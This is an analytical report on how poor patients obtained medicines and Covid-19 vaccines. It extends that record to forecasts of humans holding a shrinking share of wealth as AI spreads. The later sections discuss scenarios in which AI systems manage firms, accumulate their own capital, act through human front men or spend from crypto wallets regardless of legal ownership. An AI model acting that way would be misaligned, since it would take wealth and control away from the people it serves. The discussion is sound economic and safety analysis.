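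*Improving access to medicines via the Health Impact Fund in India* reports several of these doubts from interviews with people involved in Indian health policy. One interviewee asked who would pay for the measurement. Another thought $6 billion was too little, although it is more than all funders spent on neglected-disease research in 2023. A public health specialist argued that the poorest countries needed better health systems more than new drugs. The fund would not pay for clinics or nurses, but it would partly address this last objection by giving companies a reason to help with delivery, since they would earn nothing from a drug that stayed in the warehouse.

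The fund had not yet been tried in 2024, and the closest experiments are in rich countries. The maker of Luxturna, a gene therapy for inherited blindness, agreed to pay rebates if patients' eyesight did not improve enough. According to *Towards ethical drug pricing*, doctors test each patient within 30 to 90 days and again at 30 months. England and Wales have tried paying up to £10 million a year for a new antibiotic, based on its value rather than on how much of it hospitals use. These schemes show that health services can link payment to benefit when they have good records and a single buyer. This would be much harder for malaria patients in dozens of countries.

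### Pull funding for the rich, push funding for the poor

Matthey and Hollis (2024), in *Pull me – push you?*, point out that when rich countries want a medicine for their own citizens and the market is too weak, they usually strengthen it. Governments pay subscriptions for antibiotics, and insurers cover very high prices for rare-disease drugs. For the diseases of poor countries, the same governments rely almost entirely on grants, even for the late trials that companies normally finance.

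Matthey and Hollis see no good reason for the difference. If grants are more efficient, governments should use them for cancer and heart disease as well. DNDi says it can develop a drug for about a tenth of what industry spends. If rewards for success are more efficient, the poor should benefit from them too. Hollis helped to invent the Health Impact Fund, so he is not a neutral judge, but he and Matthey do not claim that theory settles which method is more efficient. A partnership for one disease often knows about nearly every promising project, since it may be the only funder. But a company can more easily switch to another disease where the science looks better, and several companies working separately are less likely to make the same mistake.

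Some of the reasons for the split are practical. Rich countries already have insurers that pay for successful drugs, whereas donors funding drugs for a neglected disease would have to provide almost the entire reward and keep the promise of it credible for decades. Grants have also produced acoziborole, while the two main pull schemes for poor countries have mostly rewarded products that were already finished or nearly finished.

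That last comparison is not quite fair to pull funding, because nobody has offered a large enough reward for a distant product. The hypothetical disease of the poor required a promised reward of $1.2 billion, several times the highest price anyone has paid for a voucher. Matthey and Hollis are right that only an experiment could show whether such a promise would work.

They also suggest a less respectable reason for the preference: a government can direct grants to its own institutions, but if it paid for results, it might have to pay a laboratory abroad.

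## Covid-19 vaccines: outbid while supply was short

When regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020, poor countries did not face the usual obstacles to getting a new medicine, because rich countries needed the same vaccines and had already paid for much of their development. Donors eventually raised more than $12 billion to buy doses for poorer countries. Yet in May 2022 only 16% of people in low-income countries had received at least one dose, according to *Rapid and Equitable Access to Medical Countermeasures* (Glassman, Guzman and colleagues, 2022).

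### A single buyer for the world

In the swine flu pandemic of 2009, rich countries bought up the vaccine and donated their surplus late. COVAX (Covid-19 Vaccines Global Access) began in April 2020 as an attempt to prevent a repeat. *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023), which Gavi commissioned, evaluates its design and first two years. Under the plan, rich and poor countries would buy vaccines together, and every country would receive enough for the most vulnerable 20% of its people before any country received more. Gavi bought the vaccines, WHO set the rules for sharing them, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, invested in developers.

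Richer countries that joined COVAX paid for their own doses. Gavi hoped they would treat it as insurance in case the vaccines they had ordered directly failed. Donors paid for doses for 92 poorer countries through a separate arm, the COVAX Advance Market Commitment. Gavi raised money for this arm as it went along and negotiated with manufacturers one at a time. Despite its name, the arm did not offer a fixed fund to any manufacturer that met a standard, as the pneumococcal scheme had.

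The contracts were advance purchase agreements, in which a buyer commits to buy a vaccine if regulators approve it. The buyer usually pays part of the price up front and may lose that money if the vaccine fails.

Gavi called COVAX "the only true global solution" (MSF 2021), and 193 countries joined. But even before its design was final, the United States, the European Union, China and Russia had indicated that they would not buy through it.

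### Deliveries in 2021

COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. Cooper and colleagues give these figures:

| Recipients | Target for 2021 (million doses) | Delivered (million doses) |
|---|---|---|
| 92 poorer countries | 950 | 833 |
| Countries paying for themselves | 950 | About 110 |
| Reserve for humanitarian emergencies | 50 | 3 |
| Total | About 2,000 | 957 |

The poorer countries came fairly close to their target, but most of their doses arrived late in the year. In January 2021 COVAX expected to have 640 million doses by June, but it delivered 105 million, according to the news site Verdict. Jerving (2021) reported for Devex that the total had reached only 230 million by the end of August. About three-quarters of the year's doses therefore came in the last four months. Paton (2021) reported in *Global COVID vaccine program Covax falls short of its distribution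 target* that in September COVAX cut its forecast for the year by more than a quarter, to about 1.4 billion doses. COVAX then missed the lower figure too.

### Who ordered first

Agarwal and Reed (2022), in *Financing Vaccine Equity*, collected the dates on which governments signed their own contracts with vaccine makers:

| Income group | First contract | Average contract date | Number of contracts |
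|---|---|---|---|
| High | May 2020 | December 2020 | 211 |
| Upper-middle | August 2020 | February 2021 | 135 |
| Lower-middle | August 2020 | March 2021 | 105 |
| Low | February 2021 | May 2021 | 8 |

By August 2020 the US government had deals with at least six developers that entitled it to 800 million doses if their vaccines succeeded. By March 2021 it had secured at least 1.2 billion, or between three and four for every American. Britain ordered more than five per person. COVAX's first goal was two doses for a fifth of the population, or 0.4 doses per person. At the end of 2020 COVAX had binding agreements with only two manufacturers, for 370 million doses.

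A year later, according to *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022), about 75% of people in high-income countries had received two doses. In low-income countries, about 5% had received two doses and 9% had received at least one.

### Late orders and low prices

Agarwal and Reed estimate how much of the delay came from ordering late. In their data, signing a contract one month later delayed the first delivery by 0.43 months. Low-income countries signed five months later than high-income ones on average, which accounts for about 2.2 months of delay. Low- and lower-middle-income countries waited another 1.4 months regardless of when they signed or which vaccine they chose, perhaps because of export restrictions. Late ordering therefore explains 60% of a total delay of 3.6 months. When Agarwal and Reed allowed for the longer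 queues of 2021, the total rose to 5.6 months and the share to about 75%.

These estimates cover only the first delivery under each contract, and they leave out COVAX, which supplied 79% of the doses that reached low-income countries in 2021. Only four of the eight contracts with low-income countries had led to any delivery, so the results mostly describe somewhat richer countries.

Poorer governments ordered late partly because they had less money. A rich government could afford to lose its deposit on a vaccine that failed. Poorer governments found it harder to borrow to take that risk, because the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank would not finance vaccines that regulators had not yet approved. Some governments may also have seen less reason to hurry, since their populations were younger and they could expect free doses later.

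It is less clear that a shortage of cash held back COVAX. Its donor-funded arm had $300 million in June 2020 and $2 billion that December, and Gavi has argued that this shortage slowed COVAX's purchases. But some senior insiders told Cooper and colleagues that a lack of money never delayed a finished deal. Even after it had substantial funds, COVAX took months to reach large agreements with Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson.

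COVAX may have received doses later because it paid less for them. It paid an estimated $6.75 for a dose of Pfizer's vaccine, while high-income countries paid $20.85 on average. A company short of doses could earn about three times as much per dose by supplying rich countries first. No manufacturer has admitted doing so, but many of the people Cooper and colleagues interviewed believed it had happened. Agarwal and Reed's analysis cannot show whether it did, because it adjusts for differences between vaccines but not for what each country paid for the same vaccine.

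### Reliance on one Indian manufacturer

Early on, COVAX relied most on the Serum Institute of India, the low-cost manufacturer that had joined the pneumococcal scheme late. Gavi paid the company $300 million in advance, half the price of 200 million doses at $3 each, and expected it to use the money to build more capacity. COVAX planned for the company to supply 64% of the doses it would distribute in the first five months of 2021.

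India suffered a deadly second wave that spring, and in April its government halted vaccine exports. By October the Serum Institute had supplied an estimated 867 million doses to India's own vaccination programme. The donors' investment therefore helped people in a fairly poor country, but not in the African countries relying on COVAX. India got the doses because the factories were on its territory and it had the legal power to keep their output, not because it outbid those countries.

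Cooper and colleagues think the bet was reasonable at the time, since it is not clear that anyone else could have supplied as much in early 2021. But it also reflected COVAX's preference for low prices. Glassman and colleagues point out that South Korea and South Africa met their domestic needs sooner than India and exported large amounts earlier, though at higher prices.

### Limits on factory capacity

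Almost every firm able to make the new vaccines to international standards was already making some Covid-19 vaccine. Indian companies had copied HIV drugs without help from the inventors, but a vaccine maker generally needs the developer to teach it the process. Waiving patents alone would therefore not have brought in many new producers quickly.

Brazil already had a vaccine industry, so its government could sign agreements in June 2020 to produce the AstraZeneca and Sinovac vaccines. It invested about $350 million in the AstraZeneca arrangement. The two agreements supplied 55% of Brazil's doses by the end of 2021. Few low-income countries had laboratories that could have produced the vaccines.

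### Doses that went unused

By the end of 2021, COVAX had delivered enough doses to give one to 22% of people in low-income countries, but only 9% had received a dose from any source. Allowing for second doses and other suppliers, these countries had used roughly half the doses they had received. Part of the gap arose because many doses had only just arrived.

Clinics also lacked syringes, refrigeration and staff. Some donated doses arrived so close to expiry that countries refused them. Countries asked Gavi for $400 million to help with delivery in 2021, and it had approved about 60% of that by the end of the year. In Senegal, COVAX's doses arrived after those from other suppliers, when fewer people wanted them.

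Supply was therefore the main obstacle in early 2021, but delivery and demand mattered more as doses accumulated. COVAX had a surplus in 2022, according to RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025), yet its partners still had to set up a special programme for 34 countries where less than 10% of people were vaccinated.

### Deaths that fairer sharing might have prevented

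Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* that Covid-19 vaccines prevented about 14.4 million deaths in their first year. Moore and colleagues used a model of 152 countries to estimate how many more people would have lived if the same total supply for 2021 had been used to vaccinate an equal proportion of each country's adults, oldest first.

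This would have prevented 1.3 million deaths, or 13% of the total. Deaths would have fallen by 39% in low-income countries and 25% in lower-middle-income ones, but risen by 22% in high-income countries. The model assumes that poor countries could have used the extra doses as they arrived. The unused doses of 2021 make that doubtful, so the estimated benefit may be too high.

Moore and colleagues also modelled rich countries keeping restrictions longer to make up for the vaccines they gave away. Deaths in the model then fell from 133 to 84 per 100,000 people, which implies about 3.6 million lives saved. This larger figure is less convincing because, in the model, the Delta variant never arises if infections stay low enough. The earliest known samples of Delta date from late 2020, before vaccine sharing could have had any effect.

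*Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* covers 20 low- and lower-middle-income countries and separates the effect of the number of doses from the effect of their timing. If these countries had vaccinated people as fast as selected rich countries did, they would have avoided between 54% and 94% of their Covid-19 deaths, but that would have taken many more doses. Receiving the same number of doses earlier would have prevented between 6% and 50% of the deaths, which suggests that the delay alone led to many deaths.

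### The case for the rich countries' early orders

Rich countries' orders also increased the world's supply of vaccines by letting companies start production before approval. *The Race for COVID-19 Vaccines* puts total output at 11 billion doses by the end of 2021. *The quest for more effective vaccine markets* credits large and fast public investment with helping to triple the world vaccine market within months. Ordering far more doses than a population needed also had a purpose, because nobody knew in 2020 which vaccines would work.

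New vaccines typically take years to reach poor countries, but COVAX's first international shipment of Covid-19 vaccines reached Ghana on February 24, 2021, less than three months after rich countries began vaccinating.

This is a good defence of spending early, but it is less convincing as a defence of keeping so many of the early doses. Once several vaccines had succeeded, rich governments could have released their surplus faster without undoing the investment that had produced it. Donors gave away nearly 800 million doses in 2021, and donations made up about half of COVAX's deliveries, but much of this came late in the year.

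It is harder to say what would have happened if rich countries had agreed from the start to share vaccines equally. Their governments might have spent less without the prospect of vaccinating their own citizens first, and everyone might then have waited longer. Moore and colleagues' estimates don't cover this possibility, because they hold total supply fixed.

### Absolute and relative purchasing power

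The money available to COVAX's donor-funded arm grew more than thirtyfold in a year, from $300 million to $9.6 billion, the total IMF (2021) reports after a fundraising summit in June 2021. At $5.79 a dose, the average price COVAX paid that year, $9.6 billion would have bought about 1.7 billion doses. By the end of August, COVAX had delivered 230 million doses across all its members.

A buyer's absolute purchasing power is what its budget would buy at current prices, and its relative purchasing power is the size of that budget compared with other buyers' budgets. Under the development rule for new drugs, absolute purchasing power matters most. When a vaccine is in short supply, relative purchasing power matters more, because each dose one country receives is a dose another goes without. If every buyer's budget doubles while the number of doses stays the same, the price can double without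 anyone getting more doses.

In 2021, manufacturers rationed vaccine doses largely through waiting lists rather than by raising prices, which Agarwal and Reed note stayed steady or fell. Rich governments used their money to join those lists early. When COVAX later had billions to spend, it could not buy the places those governments had already taken.

Agarwal and Reed therefore propose a $20 billion credit line that poorer countries could use as soon as WHO declares a pandemic. They concede that rich countries might still have outbid poorer ones, in which case the extra money would only have raised prices. Cooper and colleagues also doubt that COVAX could have won a bidding war even if it had received its funds earlier. But earlier orders could have encouraged companies to build more factories. According to an interview with Agarwal (2024), Gavi and two development finance institutions have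 since created a $2.5 billion fund for early purchases, an eighth of the proposed amount.

Relative purchasing power matters only until production catches up with demand, which took about a year for Covid-19 vaccines. Many people died in that time. For a good whose supply can never grow much, poorer buyers would be at a permanent disadvantage.

### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025, which WHO describes as legally binding. Once it is in force, countries that join will have to adopt policies on access to pandemic products developed with public research money, as DNDi's *Implementing Article 9.5 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026) explains. The agreement lists conditions a government could attach to a grant, such as affordable prices or licences for manufacturers in developing countries, but lets each country decide which, if any, to require.

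Negotiators have not finished the Pandemic Agreement annex that deals most directly with sharing vaccines. Under it, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and get rapid and equitable access to the resulting products. In November 2026 member states said they aimed to complete it by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that member states had not yet agreed which pathogens to cover or which laboratories and databases should take part.

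*WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026) argues that withholding samples gives poor countries little bargaining power, because companies can often get the pathogen elsewhere. Love proposes that governments enforce sharing when they authorise and buy the products. That would be easier to enforce, but the governments with the largest markets have the most influence over manufacturers, and they would have to use that influence on behalf of other countries. The United States is not taking part in the agreement, according to *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*, so the agreement would not restrain one of the largest early buyers in 2020.

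## Why humans may come to hold a smaller share of wealth

In 2021, larger budgets did little to help countries buy vaccines that other buyers had already reserved. Under one forecast about AI, humans as a whole would be in a similar position, because their money might grow but would make up a shrinking share of all money spent. The forecast depends on separate assumptions about technology, ownership and law, any of which could be wrong.

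A well-known version of this argument, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), starts from two figures for the United States. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has taken about 60% of it for over a century. (The two overlap because GDP can be counted either as spending or as income.) Most economic activity therefore consists of people making things for other people. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers and baristas will work for wages, and because the buyer earns wages too.

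If AI did the same work more cheaply, firms would need workers less, and people who lost their wages would have less to spend unless they had another income. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive this change. A firm that required a human to approve every decision would fall behind one that let AI systems choose its suppliers and investments. Training a human expert takes years, but a firm can copy a trained AI system for the cost of running it.

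### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than now, but direct a shrinking part of the economy. Growth looks excellent in official statistics, while more and more of the output goes into things like computing infrastructure for purposes unrelated to people. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy overall is rich. For example, AI systems might outbid them for land and energy, or suppliers might stop maintaining infrastructure that only people need.

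If wealth under AI control grows faster than wealth under human control, the human share necessarily shrinks, which is relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment also requires that something people need stays scarce or that its suppliers stop providing it.

### How labour's share can vanish while wages survive

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models what would happen to wages if AI could do all economically valuable work and computing power kept growing. (Restrepo, a Yale economist, discloses a seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) The model separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as live performance. The economy cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, so all of that work is eventually automated. Some supplementary work may stay with humans.

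An hour of human work is then worth at most the computing power that would be needed to replace it. This puts a ceiling on labour's share of income:

labour's share ≤ H / (Q + H)

H is the computing power needed to reproduce all human work and Q is the computing power available. H is limited by the number of people, but Q keeps growing. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. Taking 10¹⁷ for each of eight billion people makes H equal to 8 × 10²⁶, which gives these ceilings:

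| Computing power available (operations per second) | Ceiling on labour's share |
|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 44% |
| 10²⁸ | 7% |
| 10³⁰ | 0.08% |

If workers earn the most the model allows, the total wage bill is the same in every row, and only the rest of the economy grows. Restrepo puts the world's present capacity at about 10²¹, so capacity would have to grow roughly a millionfold to reach the first row. But the brain figures are a crude guide to timing. If AI needs much less computing power than a brain to do the same job, H is smaller and wages are lower.

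Comparative advantage may not protect workers for long. In trade theory, a country that is worse at making everything still gains by specialising in what it is least bad at. In an essay quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts this argument for the short term but expects it to fail once AI is cheap and capable enough. In Restrepo's model, specialisation breaks down because any bottleneck work left to humans alone would hold back growth, so computing power would go into it as well. People could still sell their labour, but for no more than it would cost to have a machine do the work.

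Restrepo also shows that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before, because otherwise some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce as they used to. The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land or energy is also scarce, people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it. Restrepo replies that wages and land rents together would still rise, but this may not help tenants, who don't receive the rents. Individual workers can also lose a great deal when machines take over the last task that only they could do. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate a worse path, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

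Economic models differ more in their predictions for wages than for labour's share of income. According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), that share falls towards zero in every canonical model of automation and growth, provided automation goes far enough. Labour could still keep a substantial share if people spend a growing part of their income on being taught, served or entertained by other people. Restrepo doubts that many would insist on a human therapist if a vastly better artificial one were available. But people do pay extra for live music when recordings are nearly free, so the question seems open.

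### What happens to the owners of capital

A fall in labour's share of income does not by itself reduce humans' share of wealth, because the income that no longer goes to workers goes to the owners of the machines, who so far are people.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel expect the owners of capital to be few. They argue that in the past, accumulating capital partly corrected the inequality it caused. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so extra capital earned less and less, while workers with better equipment earned more. If robots can swing the hammers, extra capital stays useful and this correction stops. They make no claim about when that will happen. Capital's share of income in rich countries has historically been between 20% and 40%. It recently reached 44% in US nonfarm businesses, but a change that small could have many causes.

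The richest 1% of Americans already hold 54% of the publicly traded shares that households own, and the poorer half hold 1%. The poorer half's wealth is largely in their homes, which can't be used to build computers or robots. Rich people also tend to save more and can invest in companies that are closed to the public. The research firm Sacra reports in *Anthropic* that investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026. Some of the increase was new money from investors, and all of it came while the public still could not buy shares.

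*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a milder version of the argument, in which everyone has equally good AI investment advice and earns the same return. Fortunes would then keep their relative sizes instead of becoming more unequal, but someone who started with nothing would have no wage to help them catch up.

Poor countries would face the same problem. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, whom Trammell and Patel cite, point out that these countries have been able to catch up by combining imported equipment with their own underused labour. Once machines can replace that labour, a country's income depends mainly on the capital it already has, and the populations with neglected diseases have very little.

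### Human owners, AI managers and AI owners

The human share of wealth is the fraction that humans both own and control. Discussions of AI and inequality often run together three outcomes that affect this fraction differently:

| Outcome | Legal owners | Who decides how the wealth is used | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few people own almost everything | A few people | Those people | Unchanged |
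| AI systems run firms that people own | Human shareholders | Mostly AI systems | Unchanged on paper, smaller in practice |
| AI systems own wealth themselves | People and AI systems | Each for their own part | Smaller |

Which of these happens may make little difference to somebody without shares. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) uses the same equation for a country whose AI belongs to foreigners and an economy in which AI systems keep the proceeds. In both cases, the money does not reach the residents. The difference matters for remedies, because a government can tax a billionaire or a foreign company under existing laws.

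Shareholders have little control over companies even now, which is a reason to expect AI managers to gain it. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, observes that managers know far more about a company than its investors do, and that someone who owns a small share of every company has little reason to watch any one of them. AI managers would be faster and harder to follow than human ones. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) suggests that investors may get the best returns by pooling their capital and letting a few human or AI agents direct it.

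Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, shows how far company law already lets control be separated from ownership. The founders' company holds one share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters but no right to profits. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors. Ordinary shareholders get the profits but cannot outvote the founders. All the parties are human, and the same arrangements could just as easily keep people in charge of a company that AI systems ran day to day.

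Growiec and colleagues call the case in which AI systems become owners a "dual" economy. The AI systems respect human property but accumulate machines of their own, and because their side grows faster, the human share of the whole gradually shrinks. Beren argues that even a small loss in each round of investment would erode the original owners' share. If newcomers capture 1% of the wealth each round, that share halves after 69 rounds. If the economy also grows by 10% per round, the original owners get 8.9% richer each time even as their share shrinks. Beren compares them to Europe's landed aristocrats, who owned most of the capital when the Industrial Revolution began but lost their dominance to people who built factories.

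Industrialists could legally keep what they earned, but in 2026 an AI system generally cannot own property, because the law does not treat it as a person. An agent can place orders or move money for its user, but the account belongs to a person or a company. New fortunes made by AI-run firms therefore go to other humans, and the leak Beren describes changes which people are rich. Beren also concedes that there is little direct economic incentive to build AI agents that work for themselves.

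Legal ownership does not fully protect the human share of wealth. Software that holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the contents regardless of who legally owns them, and Growiec and colleagues mention AI systems acting through human front men. Owners might also give wealth away. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", companies with human owners through which AI agents would act. An owner whose A-corp did well might pay the AI a kind of salary by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals. *Consider granting AIs freedom* goes further and discusses giving AI systems the right to own themselves and make contracts. If adopted, these proposals could reduce the human share with the owners' consent.

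### Who pays for AI in 2026

Purchasing power can influence which AI systems exist long before any of them owns anything. Developers keep and improve the systems that people pay for and drop the rest. This demand-weighted selection works quickly because buyers can easily switch. Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and move work between them as new releases come out.

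As with drugs, most of the cost of an AI model comes before it is sold. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models in the first half of 2026, and $2.4 billion on serving its customers. Revenue was $16.28 billion, so present customers were in effect helping to pay for the next models. Investors also supply money, expecting later customers to repay it. By November, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, some running to 2045, while many of its customers could cut their spending with little or no notice.

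Most of this revenue comes from businesses. About $13.1 billion of the half-year total, or 80%, came from enterprise customers paying according to use. Sacra's figures from the amended prospectus show how concentrated the spending is. The averages and the revenue from smaller customers follow from its totals:

| Anthropic's customers | Number | Revenue in the year to September 2026 | Average per customer |
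|---|---|---|---|
| Spending $100,000 or more | 11,900 | $26.1 billion (74%) | $2.2 million |
| Spending less | About 40 million | $9.2 billion (26%) | $230 |

About 0.03% of customers therefore supply three-quarters of the money. A company can evidently succeed commercially without being popular with the public. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* gives a forecast that 5.4% of American internet users will use Anthropic's Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for OpenAI's ChatGPT. Yet Anthropic overtook OpenAI in number of business customers in April 2026, according to data in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

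Individuals still matter to developers. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and OpenAI has begun testing advertisements on its free and cheapest plans. Advertisers would then pay for some of the service to reach its users, much as farmers pay for a cow's medicine to get its milk.

These figures support the claim that AI development responds to spending, and that a few thousand companies influence it more than a large number of users with little to spend. Developers do sometimes give up revenue. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its revenue came from customers breaking its rules, and it loses that revenue when it enforces the rules. The figures also don't show that the human share of wealth is falling. The businesses that buy AI have human owners and mostly serve human customers, so what a bank pays for an AI agent still depends on what people want from banks.

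### Why the human share may hold

Humans start with all the property and all the votes, whereas the poor countries that tried to buy vaccines entered a market where others already had most of the money. AI systems could become owners on a large scale only if people changed the law, failed to enforce it, or were forced to give up control. As long as humans ultimately own every firm, new AI-run firms add to human wealth however fast they grow.

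Taxes and shared ownership could then spread that wealth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed taxing capital instead of labour and using the money to give citizens ownership directly. Growiec and colleagues note that a basic income, paid to everyone in cash, soon becomes trivial in a fast-growing economy unless the government ties it to the growth of capital, whereas universal basic capital gives everyone a stake whose returns grow with the economy automatically. Korinek and Lee Lockwood, whose work they survey, favour distributing shares in AI companies broadly, partly as insurance against not knowing how AI will develop. People would have to be barred from selling their stakes, or ownership would become concentrated again.

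The kind of assets the public owns also matters. In the model Growiec and colleagues use, almost all income eventually goes to physical capital such as chips and robots, and almost none goes to AI software. A "token tax" on the use of AI models could raise a lot of money early on, but its base would shrink relative to the economy.

The main practical obstacle to taxing capital is that it can move between countries. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor puts all new money into the other country, at a 5% return it takes a little over eight years to have twice as much capital there as in the country that raised its tax. At a 100% return, it takes less than a year, and they expect returns in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5%. They therefore think an effective capital tax would require international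 agreement, and they are not optimistic about getting one.

Humans might not need a large share to live well. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that after 16 doublings of American billionaires' wealth, giving away 1% of it would be enough to provide everyone on Earth with the equivalent of $500,000. This answers the fear of absolute disempowerment well, provided that what people need becomes cheaper or more plentiful as fortunes grow. It does not address relative disempowerment, and everyone else would depend on the generosity of a few.

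The most serious doubt about these remedies is whether governments would keep using them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. A state funded by taxes on AI companies and defended by robots would need its citizens much less. Even rich owners might be insecure, since their wealth would consist of legal claims. Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, expects a state to cancel such claims in an emergency. Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They think redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts, because high incomes would no longer be needed to reward hard work and because voters see inherited wealth as less deserved.

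*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to do so, and compares the danger to the one facing states that live on oil revenue. It says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The Saudi state has long spent heavily on its citizens without depending on their taxes, though it gives them little say in how they are governed. Oil states therefore suggest that people can keep a comfortable income after a government stops needing their work, but that the government may set the terms on which they receive it. Even Saudi Arabia still relies on humans to staff its ministries and army, so it is an imperfect guide to a state that would not need them.

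## What the cases predict for humans with a smaller share

Oil states offer some evidence of how a government may treat people whose work it no longer needs. The closest evidence of how markets may treat them is how markets have treated poor patients. Four factors help explain why some of those cases went better than others: whether richer buyers needed the same product, whether its supply was fixed, who paid what the patients could not, and whether that support lasted.

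| Case | Did richer buyers need the same product? | Was supply fixed? | Who supplied the missing money? | Did the support last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping sickness | No, though one drug came out of cancer research | No | Drug companies, then donors | Since 2001, but donors are cutting back |
| River blindness | Yes, farmers bought it for their animals | No | Merck for the tablets, aid agencies for delivery | Tablets since 1987, but delivery money fell in 2025 |
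| Livestock diseases | Yes, the animals' owners | No | The owners | As long as treating the animals pays |
| Rare diseases in the United States | No | No | Insurers and taxpayers | Since 1983, though Congress halved the tax credit |
| HIV in adults | Yes | No, once factories could copy the drugs | Rich patients for the research, donors for treatment | Aid fell by a quarter in 2025 |
| Pneumococcal disease | Largely | For some years, by factory capacity | Gavi and its donors | Yes, under binding contracts |
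| Covid-19 | Yes | For about a year | Donors | It arrived after the worst of the shortage |

In every row, someone other than the patient supplied the missing money. When rich and poor people needed the same product, it usually got invented, but the shared need did not determine who received it. Once Indian factories could copy HIV drugs, they could make as much as donors ordered. In early 2021, though, manufacturers could not make enough Covid-19 vaccine, and the countries that had ordered first got most of it.

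Support tended to last where it cost the giver little or where a law or contract required it. Merck has given away a cheap tablet for nearly four decades, and American voters have kept the Orphan Drug Act for even longer. Grants that donors must renew every few years and help in kind have been less dependable. Large drug companies used to share compounds and expertise with non-profit developers, but DNDi's *Innovation is Hope* (2026) reports that many of them have stopped research on infectious diseases "in favour of more profitable markets".

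Seven cases cannot establish a rule, and these seven make rescue look more likely than it is, because somebody eventually acted on each disease. Buruli ulcer would have "nobody" in the fourth column, since Pedrique and colleagues found no one running a trial for it.

Applying this record to humans and AI is an inference, and so are the model and predictions that follow, because no group has yet gone from holding all the world's wealth to holding a small fraction of it.

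### Share and amount in one model

Under the development rule, the outcome depends on how an amount of money compares with a fixed cost, while in a queue for vaccines it depends on how much money one buyer has relative to another. A hypothetical economy with both shows when a falling share would hurt.

At first, humans do all the spending. The economy then grows a thousandfold while the human share of spending falls to 1%. AI systems, or firms they control, do the rest of the spending. The table covers a medicine that only humans need, with the same cost per success as in the earlier example, assuming humans always spend the same fraction of their money on it.

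| Invented example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $100 trillion | $100,000 trillion |
| Human share of spending | 100% | 1% |
| Human spending | $100 trillion | $1,000 trillion |
| Total margin from the medicine | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Cost per success, if research prices stay the same | $1.25 billion | $1.25 billion |
| Cost per success, if research prices rise with the economy | $1.25 billion | $1,250 billion |
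| Human share of land, if all buyers spend the same fraction on it | 100% | 1% |

If the economy grows a thousandfold while the human share of spending falls from 100% to 1%, human spending still rises tenfold. This holds only when the economy grows by a larger factor than the human share shrinks. If the economy grew only fiftyfold, humans would spend half as much as before.

If research prices stay the same, humans get more new medicines than before. A drug that would once have earned a margin of $200 million, too little to justify developing it, now earns $2 billion and is worth developing. The other buyers' enormous wealth makes no difference, because they are not competing for anything the developer needs.

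Land is different because nobody can make more of it. Total spending on land has risen a thousandfold, and its price with it, while humans have only ten times as much to spend. They can therefore afford a hundredth of what they had. The outcome is less bleak if other buyers have little use for land. Let s be the human share of all spending, a the fraction of their money that humans spend on land, and b the fraction that the others spend. Humans then get this share of the land:

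sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

If humans hold 1% of the wealth (s) and spend 10% of it on land (a), they get 1% of the land when the others also spend 10%, but about half of it when the others spend only 0.1%. Humans could not gain much by spending a larger fraction. If they spent half their wealth on land while the others spent 10%, they would still get less than 5% of the land.

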